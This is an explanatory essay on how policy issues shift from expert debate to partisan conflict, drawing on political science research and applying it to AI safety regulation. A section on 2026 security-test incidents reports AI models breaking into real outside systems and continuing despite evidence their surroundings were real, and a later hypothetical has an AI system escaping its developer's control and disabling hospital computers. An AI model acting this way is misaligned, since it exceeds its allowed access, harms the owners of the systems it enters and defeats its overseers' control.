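# How policy issues move from expert debate into partisan politics, and what this means for AI safety regulation

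## Expert policymaking, public controversy and partisan conflict

Governments decide far more questions than voters or politicians can follow. Officials, scientists and the affected firms settle most of them, from food additives to aircraft parts, with little public attention or involvement by political parties. This is called technocratic policymaking. Some issues become politicised, which means they gain public attention, draw in more actors and become contested. A politicised issue may then become partisan, with the main parties' leaders, and then their voters, taking opposing positions.

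Politicisation does not always lead to party conflict, because an issue can be prominent in the news for months without dividing the parties. Salience is how much attention an issue receives from the public, the media or politicians. The partisan gap measures party division as the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on the same survey question. If 70 per cent of one party's supporters favour a law and 40 per cent of the other's do, the gap is 30 points.

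AI safety regulation means rules intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, for instance by requiring developers to test a system before release or report accidents. Much of it is technical and therefore suited to experts, but it also involves jobs, children, national security and the power of large companies, all of which parties already argue about. Most research on how issues move from experts to parties concerns the United States, though some of the most careful measurement comes from Western Europe's multi-party systems. Hardly any of the classic work concerns AI, so lessons for AI are inferences from other subjects.

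### Why most issues stay with experts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in short bursts. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, attribute this pattern to limited attention. Congress and the president can handle only a few prominent issues at a time, so thousands of others go to small communities of officials, specialist legislators and interest groups, which work in parallel and adjust policy in small steps.

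Baumgartner and Jones call such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. A policy monopoly is supported by an institution with recognised responsibility for the subject and by a favourable policy image. A policy image is the prevailing public understanding of what an issue is about and whether it is good or bad. As long as Americans associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical skill, the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and certain congressional committees could run nuclear policy largely among themselves.

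Insiders try to keep outsiders out of policymaking. According to Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory, they usually argue that the problem is basically solved and only the details remain, that the subject is dull, or that it is too technical for outsiders. Insiders also learn not to take their grievances elsewhere. Someone who loses a decision and complains to the press brings in newcomers, who dilute everyone's influence, including the complainer's. Elections disrupt these arrangements less than one might expect, because ministers of any party depend on officials for advice and the officials depend on specialist organisations.

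A policy monopoly breaks down when its image and its venue change together. A policy venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as an agency, court, legislature or state government. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about reactor safety at public licensing hearings. Cairney recounts that by the 1970s negative articles on nuclear power had begun to outnumber positive ones, and more institutions had become involved. Environmental groups also sought new venues for issues beyond nuclear power. After losing regulatory decisions inside one branch of the federal government, they appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. Congress then passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which gave the groups better access to the courts.

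Crime policy shows that an issue can move quickly beyond specialists and later return to them. In the late 1960s, American press coverage of crime, the share of people naming it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to its usual specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which of the three started the process, because each reinforced the others.

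Punctuated equilibrium is a theory of when an issue spreads beyond specialists and when policy changes abruptly. It does not require Republicans and Democrats to take opposite sides, and it mostly leaves open why some of these issues divide the parties and others do not.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political economist Pepper Culpepper asked who benefits when an issue gets little public attention. Culpepper examined the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The stakes are high because takeovers lead to layoffs and undo bargains between managers and workers. Yet the public rarely pays attention, and parties and legislatures are largely absent, so organised managers end up making the rules. Culpepper attributes their success to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and explicitly rejects campaign donations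 as the explanation. *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of the book, adds that reporters also defer to managers' expertise, which leaves challengers short of information and allies. The book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

Culpepper (2021) reviewed a decade of later research in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* and described some exceptions to this tendency. In Switzerland, business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, as his argument would predict. But when they united against a proposed inheritance tax, they said it would kill small and medium-sized firms, the press took up the theme, and the tax failed. Danish unions are also as good as employers at backroom bargaining. Low public attention therefore favours groups already involved in policymaking,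 and greater attention weakens their advantage but doesn't reliably reverse it.

AI developers know more about their own systems than any legislator does. If Culpepper is right, they should have the most influence over rules that few people notice, such as technical standards for testing, and less over rules that parents or workers watch closely. This is an inference from his argument, since he did not study AI.

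### How the losing side widens a dispute

E. E. Schattschneider's presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), gives the standard account of who tries to bring more people into a conflict. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people take part. If Tom and Dick are quarrelling and Harry joins in, the quarrel changes no matter what Harry does. Whoever is winning a small fight therefore wants to keep it small, which Schattschneider called the privatisation of conflict. Whoever is losing appeals to public authority and tries to make the fight bigger, which he called its socialisation.

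In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), excerpted in the graduate students' notes *Schattschneider* on Wikisum, Schattschneider reasoned that widening a conflict can help the losing side because newcomers are very unlikely to reinforce both sides equally. A side that is certain to lose in private therefore risks little by involving others, while the winning side risks a great deal. The winning side's best defence is to deny the dispute a venue. Schattschneider noted that one of the surest ways to check a conflict is to provide no arena for it, or no public agency with the power to act on it.

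He offered all this as a way of looking at politics, and said that a point of view cannot be proved. European trade policy comes closer to a test. Cabras (2024), in *Explaining the politicization of EU trade agreement negotiations*, compared 19 agreements that the European Union had negotiated, or was still negotiating, since the early 1990s. Thousands of people marched in Brussels in September 2016 over the talks with the United States and Canada. In the American case, an initially small group of civil society organisations had expanded the dispute, much as Schattschneider would have expected. But most recent talks drew little public interest, including those with Japan, whose regulatory provisions went just as deep. Cabras found that politicisation required a combination of conditions, which suggests that losers do not always find an audience, even if they may always have a reason to look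 for one. The most important condition was the Lisbon Treaty, which created a new venue for these disputes by giving the European Parliament the power to refuse consent to a trade agreement. Public support for the EU and the expected costs of adjusting to foreign competition also mattered.

Schattschneider also argued that conflicts compete with one another. A community cannot split along a dozen lines at once, so the most intense division displaces weaker ones, and a dispute that cuts across the dominant division has difficulty becoming important. Where the dominant division is between two parties, as in the United States today, it seems to follow that a dispute that spreads beyond specialists will either fade or divide people along party lines. Wikisum quotes Schattschneider's warning that expanding a conflict can have consequences "extremely distasteful to the original participants".

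### Four conditions an issue can be in

Salience and party division vary separately, so it helps to distinguish four conditions.

Experts lead policymaking on corporate takeovers, while few voters follow the rules and parties seldom take a position. The public cares about child abuse and broadly agrees on it, and no party campaigns for the other side. European integration has long been contested, but not along party lines in much of Western Europe, because supporters and critics belong to the same mainstream parties. Climate policy in the United States is partisan, with Republican and Democratic leaders on opposing sides.

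The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Political scientists call a subject like child abuse a valence issue, meaning that only one position on it is respectable. Cairney points out that this agreement often covers only the problem. People who all condemn child abuse or drug abuse still disagree about who is responsible and what to do. A concrete proposal may therefore be enough to start a conflict over a prominent issue on which people appear to agree. Partisan issues can also divide parties internally. Wendler (2022), in *The politicization of climate change governance*, describes sharp polarisation over climate both between and within the two American parties.

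Party leaders have a reason to avoid issues that divide their own parties, as European integration does. Leaders of mainstream parties often favour integration more than their voters do, and Grande and Hutter (2015), in *Authority transfer or membership conflict*, expect such leaders to play the subject down to avoid conflict within the party and alienating supporters.

### Measuring politicisation

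Most researchers now measure politicisation along three dimensions. In *Development policy under fire*, a study of how European aid policy became less technocratic, Hackenesch, Bergmann and Orbie define them as the attention an issue receives, the distance between the actors' views, and the growth in the number of actors who engage in the debate. All three matter. Cabras notes that a bitter quarrel among officials and lobbyists behind closed doors is contestation, but it becomes politicisation only when a broader public hears of it.

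Hutter and Grande (2014), in *Politicizing Europe in the National Electoral Arena*, introduced an index that combines the three. Its form is:

politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)

Multiplying by salience means an issue nobody discusses in public scores zero, even if people disagree strongly about it in private. In their later study of 86 national debates on European integration, Grande and Hutter measured each term from newspaper reports, using about 17,000 coded statements from six countries. Salience is the average number of articles per day in the periods they sampled. Actor expansion is the share of statements that come from outside the government, such as from opposition leaders or civil society groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Polarisation also runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means all the actors agree and the highest scores are for two opposed camps of about equal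 weight.

The average debate scored 0.26. Grande and Hutter treat debates above that score as politicised, and those more than one standard deviation higher, above 0.62, as exceptionally so. The French debate on the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set up the European Union and committed it to a common currency, scored highest, at 1.87. The German debate on the same treaty scored far lower, although Germans stood to lose the Deutschmark. High stakes alone did not produce a public fight. France, unlike Germany, held a referendum on the treaty. Across the whole set, debates with a referendum averaged 1.01, compared with 0.16 for the rest.

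An invented example, with made-up figures, shows what the index can miss. Suppose a country with two parties, A and B, is considering a rule that makes manufacturers report failures of medical implants. Manufacturers oppose the rule, while patients' groups and politicians from both parties support it. Then a run of failures triples the coverage but changes nothing else about the debate.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
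|---|---|---|
| Salience (articles per day) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Actor expansion (share of statements from outside government) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Polarisation among all actors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Index | 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3 | 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.9 |
| Party A supporters in favour | 70% | 80% |
| Party B supporters in favour | 70% | 80% |
| Partisan gap | 0 points | 0 points |

The index triples, from just above Grande and Hutter's average to well above their threshold for exceptional politicisation. Public opinion also shifts, but the partisan gap stays at zero throughout because the dispute is between manufacturers and everyone else.

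*Politicizing immigration in Western Europe* (Grande, Schwarzbözl and Fatke, 2019) uses a narrower version of the index that comes closer to measuring party conflict. It drops actor expansion and multiplies salience by the variance in the parties' positions. On that measure the implant rule scores zero both before and after, since the parties agree. Across national election campaigns in six countries, the correlation between how much the parties and the press discussed immigration and how far apart the parties stood on it was −0.03, which is practically zero. This is direct evidence, though from one issue in one region, that attention and party division can move independently.

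Index values from different studies may not be comparable. Hutter (2016), in *Methodological Appendix*, explains that for election campaigns the researchers measured salience as a percentage of all coded statements rather than as articles per day, so campaign scores and treaty-debate scores are not on the same scale. Wendler objects more fundamentally that the concept of politicisation merges quite different observations about public resonance, thematic scope and the quality of the argument. This objection matters for party conflict because a single high score may reflect a prominent debate, one with many participants or one with sharp disagreement. It is safer to report the components separately, alongside the partisan gap.

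### From attention to party conflict

Put together, these ideas give a chain of four steps from expert policymaking to partisan conflict:

1. Attention to the issue rises.
2. More actors join the debate.
3. Party leaders take opposite sides.
4. Voters follow their leaders.

Attention may rise because of an accident, which the political scientist Thomas Birkland would call a focusing event, or because of a scandal, a change in media coverage or a deliberate campaign. Those who join the debate may include legislators, courts, churches, unions and the lasting alliances that scholars call advocacy coalitions. Voters follow by using party cues, meaning information about where a party or its leaders stand. Cues should matter most on the issues people know least about. Cabras cites research which found that cues and framing from political elites were major drivers of opinion on trade agreements,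 a subject few citizens understand in detail. Much of AI regulation is at least as obscure, so voters probably rely on party cues there too.

Real cases do not always follow this order. Party leaders sometimes draw attention to a subject that nobody was discussing. Grande and colleagues cite an earlier comparative study of immigration, which concluded that politicisation came largely from the top, with governing parties especially important. Whatever the order, an issue becomes partisan only if leaders take opposing positions. A noisy debate with many participants does not make them do so, but four factors may push them to. These factors come from separate lines of research, so their relative weight is uncertain.

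An event may become a partisan issue if blame for it falls on one party's allies. According to a study that Cairney summarises, the competing explanations for the 1992 Los Angeles riots included Republican neglect of race relations and the failure in inner cities of the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's Democratic social programmes of the 1960s. Each of these placed blame on one party's side and so gave the other party something to attack. Other explanations, such as police racism or a breakdown of law and order, implicated neither party. An AI accident would probably follow this pattern. If the developer's owners were prominent backers of one party, that party would have reason to defend it and the other would have reason to campaign on the accident, whereas neither would have much reason to do so if the developer had friends in both parties.

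A proposed remedy may fit an existing party divide even when the harm it addresses does not. Schattschneider observed in 1957 that one major American party tended to be for government and the other against it. A remedy that requires a new agency, a licence or a large budget raises that disagreement whatever problem it is meant to solve. By this reasoning, a federal licensing body for AI would meet party opposition sooner than a duty to publish test results, though both might address the same danger.

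An organised group may be tied to one party. In the passages that Wikisum quotes, Schattschneider wrote that American business had no party to turn to except the Republicans, and that labour usually had nowhere to go but the Democrats. When such a group takes up an issue, the issue is associated with its party from the start. But Schattschneider also saw that a group that cannot leave its party has limited power over it, and he thought this gave the Republican Party considerable latitude in dealing with business. A group's ties to a party therefore make the party more likely to adopt the group's position, but do not oblige its leaders to fight for it.

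Finally, leaders may see an electoral gain. The evidence here is stronger than for the other three, though it is European. Grande and colleagues studied 44 national campaigns and found that the politicisation of immigration was not correlated with changes in the number of arrivals or with unemployment. The behaviour of radical right populist parties did help to explain it. These parties acted as issue entrepreneurs, promoting a subject that others had ignored and taking a position far from the average party's. Such small challengers have little room in the American two-party system. The nearest equivalent is probably an ambitious candidate or a faction inside a major party, and either would have most to gain from AI regulation if the other party's leaders had already committed themselves to an unpopular position.

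## Crises and accidents

An accident can turn a subject that only specialists followed into front-page news overnight. Whether it also divides the political parties varies widely, even among countries that face the same shock.

### How an accident becomes a political event

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws attention to a policy problem. People can see the harm without an expert's help, as with oil on a beach. News coverage jumps, and Congress reacts more than proportionately, because each additional story influences legislators more during a media storm than in an ordinary week. Interest groups offer proposals they usually had ready, since public interest can fade before a new plan is written. Their opponents try to keep the issue from growing, for instance by calling the event a freak accident. Both sides testify at committee hearings, and sometimes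 a bill follows.

The political scientist John Kingdon called such an opening a policy window. In his account, it leads to major change only if a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together before it closes.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also lead groups to mobilise, and groups often tried to widen or contain the dispute afterwards. But the effects varied with the kind of event and with who already worked on the subject.

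His earlier book, *After Disaster* (1997), defines a focusing event more strictly than everyday usage does. The event must also be fairly rare, its harm must fall mainly on one place or group, and the public must learn of it at about the same time as policymakers. The last condition matters a good deal for an issue that experts control, because officials and firms normally hear of a problem first and can decide how to present it. They don't have time to do this after a sudden accident, such as a tanker running aground.

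Hurricanes and earthquakes led to different politics. Few organised groups outside government campaigned on hurricane policy, so even a destructive storm led mostly to talk of relief, with little argument about prevention. After each big earthquake, a community of seismologists and engineers pressed for more research and safer buildings, and met little organised opposition. An oil spill, unlike a natural disaster, is someone's fault, and environmental groups and oil companies had been opponents for years before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989.

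That spill broke a long deadlock in Congress over who should pay for such damage. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and no member of either chamber voted against the final text. Industry and environmentalists had fought over the law, which shows that a disaster can produce well-organised conflict without dividing Republicans and Democrats. The damage was on television and one company was plainly responsible, so neither party had much to gain by defending the company.

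Nuclear power also had organised supporters and opponents, but its best-known American accident, at Three Mile Island, did little visible harm. Supporters could cite it as proof that the safety systems worked, while opponents could cite it as proof that those systems had nearly failed.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation, and nobody died at the time. But officials contradicted one another in public, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. Big Think's article *Going Nuclear*, on media coverage of the industry, quotes the headline "Nuclear Nightmare" and argues that the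 accident helped start a long run of stories about construction flaws, incompetence and bad management at other plants.

The nuclear industry had lost the American public's confidence before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Baumgartner and Jones (1991). In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for the book that set out their theory, they wrote that Americans were convinced in 1955 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and just as convinced two decades later that it was dangerous. That places the reversal around 1975, four years before the accident.

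To trace such changes, Baumgartner and Jones coded magazine articles from the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, coverage in *The New York Times* and records of congressional hearings. They added regulatory data and stock indices. To see whether attention was simply following events, they also used "reality checks", their term for figures on how serious the underlying problem was. The method later grew into the Policy Agendas Project, a group of databases that Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson describe in *Studying Policy Dynamics*.

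Baumgartner and Jones distinguish two ways in which an issue expands, based on their work on nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco. In a wave of enthusiasm, attention rises because people have high hopes for a technology, and government sets up institutions to promote it. In a wave of criticism, attention rises because people have turned against the technology, and those institutions come under attack. Nuclear power went through both, and press coverage of it had already turned mostly critical by the 1970s, as the previous section described. Baumgartner and Jones argue that every policy has competing images but that the public tends to attend to one at a time, which would explain why the change looked so complete.

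Nuclear policy and reactor orders had also changed before 1979. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, and dissolved its own Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Utilities placed their last orders of the period in 1978, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1974. They did so partly because construction costs had risen and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock.

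Ordinary voters had probably not moved as far as the 1991 proposal implies. In June 1976 Californians voted about two to one against a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power much more severely. Three Mile Island seems to have created a broad audience for doubts that activists, journalists and some legislators already had. Public opinion became evenly split, and utilities abandoned many more planned reactors between 1980 and 1984.

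The Three Mile Island accident changed how nuclear safety experts worked but did not remove them from their role. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, whose report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training and emergency planning. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. Neither reform required Democrats and Republicans to take opposite sides. In their 1980 platforms, however, the Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternatives became available, while the Republicans wanted to speed up the use of nuclear energy. By then the dispute over safety had merged with a wider one about energy supply and environmental regulation, on which the parties already leaned different ways.

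### COVID-19 and a rapid party divide

COVID-19 fits Birkland's definition badly because it arrived over weeks, caused harm for years, and affected nearly every place at once. It still came to dominate American politics in March 2020, when the parties were already talking about it differently.

Green, Edgerton, Naftel and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive Consensus*, studied nearly 31,000 tweets about COVID-19 that members of Congress sent from mid-January to the end of March. They measured polarisation by how accurately a statistical model could identify the author's party from a tweet's text and date. Democrats sent nearly two-thirds of the tweets and stressed threats to public health and workers, while Republicans put more emphasis on China and businesses. Polarisation peaked in mid-February, before the virus had disrupted most Americans' lives, and continued into March.

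This measure shows that politicians diverged early in wording and emphasis, but not necessarily in their views. For example, a Democrat who writes about nurses may not disagree with a Republican who writes about restaurants.

Newspapers soon featured politicians prominently in their coverage of COVID-19. In *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020) studied 6,985 stories that mentioned the virus at least three times, published by major newspapers and by ABC, CBS and NBC between 1 March and 26 May. They counted words for politicians, such as "Republican", "Democrat" or "Trump", and words for scientists and health officials. This measure of politicisation is narrower than the three-part index in the previous section, since it records only how prominent politicians are.

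Newspaper mentions of politicians rose sharply between 6 and 13 March and outnumbered mentions of scientists after the middle of the month. Network news had no such jump, and it mentioned the two groups about equally when counted with one word list and scientists more often when counted with the other. Newspaper stories about the virus averaged 1.59 mentions of politicians, compared with 1.33 in recent newspaper stories on global warming. Coverage of the virus became political in about a week, a change that took many years in climate coverage.

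To measure polarisation, Hart and colleagues took 200-word passages that mentioned one party's politicians but not the other's. They removed party names and first names, then used a program called Wordfish to place the passages on a scale according to their vocabulary. Passages about Republicans differed significantly from passages about Democrats in March, April and May, in newspapers and on television. The difference did not grow significantly from month to month, so it seems to have been there from the start.

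Some of the difference in language may reflect who held which office. The study's Republican words include "White House" and "administration", and its Democratic words include the names of several governors. An article about federal supplies and one about a state lockdown would use different language even if all the politicians in them agreed. The study didn't test how the coverage affected readers, and it suggests only that the coverage may have contributed to the public's divisions.

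Partisan division over COVID-19 varied by question. In surveys that Hart and colleagues cite, 83 per cent of Republicans and 18 per cent of Democrats rated President Trump's response as good or excellent. Yet the public broadly agreed on restricting travel into the country, closing schools and cancelling large events. The partisan gap in confidence in medical scientists, already present in 2019, also widened by April 2020, as Democrats' confidence rose and Republicans' stayed flat.

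Canada faced the same virus at the same time without this division. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examines tweets by members of Parliament from the three national parties with official status, from 1 January to 28 March 2020. They wrote little about the virus until early March, when all three parties began discussing it more at the same time. None of the 1,260 tweets that mentioned it called the danger exaggerated. All three parties put roughly equal stress on social distancing and hygiene. The evidence covers only the first weeks, but it shows that a pandemic does not necessarily divide parties.

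One likely reason for the difference is that Trump and leading conservative commentators publicly played down the risk in a year when he was seeking re-election, so any judgement on the pandemic was also a judgement on the president. Canada's opposition parties also had a government to criticise but chose not to dispute the danger, which shows that an incentive to fight does not determine what leaders do. American officials also differed among themselves. Heseltine analysed more than four million of their posts from January 2020 to September 2022 in *Polarizing Online Elite Rhetoric at the Federal, State, and Local Level*, and found that federal officials were less likely to post about COVID-19 than those at other levels.

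### When the same shock divides only some countries

*Patterns of politicization following triggering events* (2024) compares seven countries: Austria, Belgium, Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. This gives firmer evidence than comparing two countries, which would differ in too many ways to settle much. The paper looks at three shocks that could have started a fight over immigration: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2005 riots in the suburbs of Paris, and the protests in early 2006 over anti-Islam cartoons in a Danish newspaper. All three began outside the seven countries, so each country had roughly the same opportunity to react. None was obviously about immigration. Most of the September 11 attackers, for example, were Saudi citizens and not immigrants, so a politician in Austria or Belgium had to connect the attacks to immigrants there.

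Coders read one newspaper in each country and recorded political claims, meaning public demands, proposals or criticisms. Claims about immigration averaged 1.5 a day in the year before the events and 3.1 a day in the four weeks after. A country's level of attention before the events was practically uncorrelated with its level afterwards (−0.025).

When the anti-immigration party was in opposition, each extra ten percentage points of parliamentary seats was associated with about four more claims a day. The party's size had no effect when it was in government. A governing party shares responsibility for the policy it would like to attack and has to keep its coalition partners.

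Anti-immigration parties did not usually start the exchange. Most of the study's 55 statistical models of who responded to whom from one day to the next showed no clear pattern. Where there was one, governments tended to speak first and others to follow. In Austria and Belgium, though, mainstream parties often took the opposite position the day after the anti-immigration party spoke. The study concludes that these parties' influence was mostly indirect. Mainstream parties would have preferred silence because their own voters were divided over immigration, but they probably feared losing votes if they said nothing.

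The evidence is weaker than the regression suggests. The study covers only 21 combinations of country and event. The largest anti-immigration party in opposition, in Belgium, held about 12 per cent of the seats, so the estimate of around ten claims a day when such a party holds 20 per cent goes beyond the observed data. The case with the most claims was Belgium after the cartoons, so one country may account for much of the result.

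If the finding holds, it suggests that an American crisis will become partisan more easily when a party out of power can attack without dividing its own supporters. The United States nearly always has a large party that does not hold the presidency, but it is much less certain that the party's voters will agree about the issue. On AI, their level of agreement may determine how eagerly the party's leaders make an accident a political issue.

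### The test break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had several accidents that might have become focusing events. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour reckless because the models continued despite evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

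The political responses that followed are hard to attribute to these cases. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It had not become law when *Reason* magazine examined it in November. The Trump administration instead signed voluntary commitments with developers on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under them to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The bill and the commitments both came soon after the disclosures, but by then concern about AI had many other sources.

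The incidents fell well short of Birkland's standard. They caused little harm that the public could see. The companies learned of them first and could explain them in their own words, so they largely avoided the surprise that makes a tanker accident hard to manage. Several competing developers had the same problem, which also made it hard to pin the blame on a firm close to one party.

### Would a "warning shot" bring regulation?

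Many people who work on AI governance expect a worse event to do what these did not. They call it a warning shot, an event that makes extreme future dangers vivid but stops short of global catastrophe. They argue that the danger still seems speculative or like science fiction to most voters and politicians, but that once people have watched an AI system cause serious harm, they will accept strict rules and rival governments will cooperate.

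The usual precedent is the explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, which spread fallout across much of Europe. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them.

Sceptics argue that governments could act quickly after Chernobyl because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had members on both sides of the Cold War and employed people who could draft a treaty. Three Mile Island had harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty, although the industry's new inspection body later served as a model for an international one. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding action plan. Even the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which followed an alarming discovery, relied on institutions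 and substitute chemicals that were already available. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million deaths, and governments have since done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic.

A crisis would start a public debate about AI only if people knew that AI was responsible, and a pathogen designed with its help might look natural. Harm may also come through a series of small incidents that people get used to. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI agents to steal data from nine Mexican government agencies, but this did not start a worldwide debate. Public reaction seems to depend more on disruption to daily life than on technical sophistication. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to suspend fuel deliveries to the south-eastern United States, and the queues for petrol probably made a greater impression on Americans than more advanced attacks on Ukraine's electricity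 grid had.

A serious event could increase support for AI development. After a cyberattack, governments may want more AI for defence, and after seeing a rival's autonomous weapons, they may want their own. Such an event leads to restraint only if people blame the technology and do not decide that they need more of it.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives some idea of what sudden attention to AI can do. Although it was a demonstration of capability rather than a disaster, thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks, European legislators amended their planned AI Act, and several governments founded AI safety institutes. But Britain's international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 ended with a non-binding declaration.

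These historical comparisons use a few famous cases, mostly about treaties, chosen partly because people in the AI debate already cite them. They cannot show how often disasters lead to regulation, and they offer little evidence about political parties. But they support Kingdon's point about preparation. People can interpret an accident in several ways, and those who already have an explanation and a draft law are best placed to use it. If only one party's allies have an AI proposal ready, the first bill to reach Congress after an accident will probably look like that party's bill.

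### Whom each party would blame

Three hypothetical crises, all set in the United States under a Republican president, illustrate how much reactions may depend on who or what is blamed. The likely reactions are inferences from the cases above.

In the first case, an experimental system escapes its developer's control and disables hospital computers for a week. This is closest to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because the harm is visible and a private company is responsible. Members of both parties could condemn the company, unless its owners were major backers of one party. Democrats might also criticize the administration for relying on voluntary commitments. The parties would probably disagree more sharply later, if the proposed remedy were a new licensing agency.

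Suppose instead that a hostile foreign state uses AI to shut down American ports. Both parties would blame the foreign state first, and many politicians would argue that American developers needed fewer restrictions to keep up. But blaming a foreign power can become one party's theme while the other asks why the government was unprepared. In the congressional tweets about COVID-19, Republicans emphasised China more than Democrats did. If the attackers had used an American company's model, the company would be blamed too, and the parties might disagree about whether its carelessness or the enemy's hostility was the main problem.

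The third crisis is a failure inside government. An AI system that a federal agency uses to check benefit claims wrongly stops payments to a million pensioners. This would probably divide the parties fastest. Democrats could blame the president directly, while Republicans would have reason to defend him or to blame the contractor, the civil servants or an earlier administration that bought the system. The 65-point gap over Trump's handling of COVID-19 shows how strongly voters can split over a president's performance. If a state with a Democratic governor had run the system, the roles would reverse. In either case the argument might have little to do with AI safety, because the parties could fight for months over who had failed the pensioners while agreeing that agencies should test such systems before using them.

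## Scandals and warnings from insiders

Unlike a crisis, which does its harm in the open, a scandal begins with something kept secret. According to *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026), every scandal has three features: someone breaks a law or a norm, the public finds out, and the press covers the story heavily because people disapprove.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event would exclude most scandals, because insiders know of the harm before the public does. Culpepper and colleagues think this is too strict. Goldman Sachs knew long before the public that the market was failing, yet the financial crisis of 2008 still focused attention on banks.

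Part of the offence in a scandal is usually that insiders knew about the problem before the public did. A scandal also discredits the people whom everyone would normally ask to explain it. Few people want to hear from accountants after an accounting fraud, whereas the public still listens to seismologists after an earthquake. Technocratic policymaking depends on public trust in experts, so a scandal can damage it more than an accident would.

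### From disclosure to demands for outside control

Most scandals start when an employee, a reporter, a hacker or an investigator discloses something. Journalists and opponents settle on a culprit, which may be a person, a company or a whole profession. A legislature, court or regulator investigates, and its hearings and documents keep the story in the news. Critics then demand that an outsider supervise the firm or profession, which had been supervising itself.

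In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee about a case of this kind. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, led a subcommittee that could demand documents from banks. Goldman Sachs handed over about two million emails, apparently expecting that nobody would read them all. Levin's staff found bankers discussing the "shitty deal" they had sold to a client. Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, show that the subcommittee's hearings gave reporters a clear story and made Goldman and its chief executive public symbols of the financial industry. Republican senators had been blocking the Dodd–Frank financial reform bill, but they did not want to defend Goldman on television, and they stopped blocking it within days.

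Most Republican senators still opposed the Dodd–Frank financial reform bill in 2010, and only three voted for the final text. Eight years earlier, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress had passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate governance with only three votes against. *Banklash* (Culpepper, Jung and Lee, 2024) points out that the House's Republican majority had opposed that law just weeks before. WorldCom's collapse that summer had added a second culprit, and an election was months away. Enron's chairman had been a prominent donor to President George W. Bush, so a culprit's ties to one party do not always divide Congress.

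The parties don't have to disagree at any point in this sequence. Lee told Grossmann that most people don't think of a bank or a technology company as belonging to a party, so they can be angry at it together. A politician's scandal, by contrast, can divide people by party. In 1998 Republicans considered President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky grounds for impeachment, while Democrats thought it had little to do with how he governed. A company's scandal can do the same if the culprit has ties to one party, or if both parties condemn the company for different reasons and therefore want different remedies.

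### Experiments on bank scandals

The best evidence on how scandals affect public opinion comes from the *Banklash* experiments. In early 2020, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Between February and May, 17,474 of them returned and read a short, randomly assigned news article.

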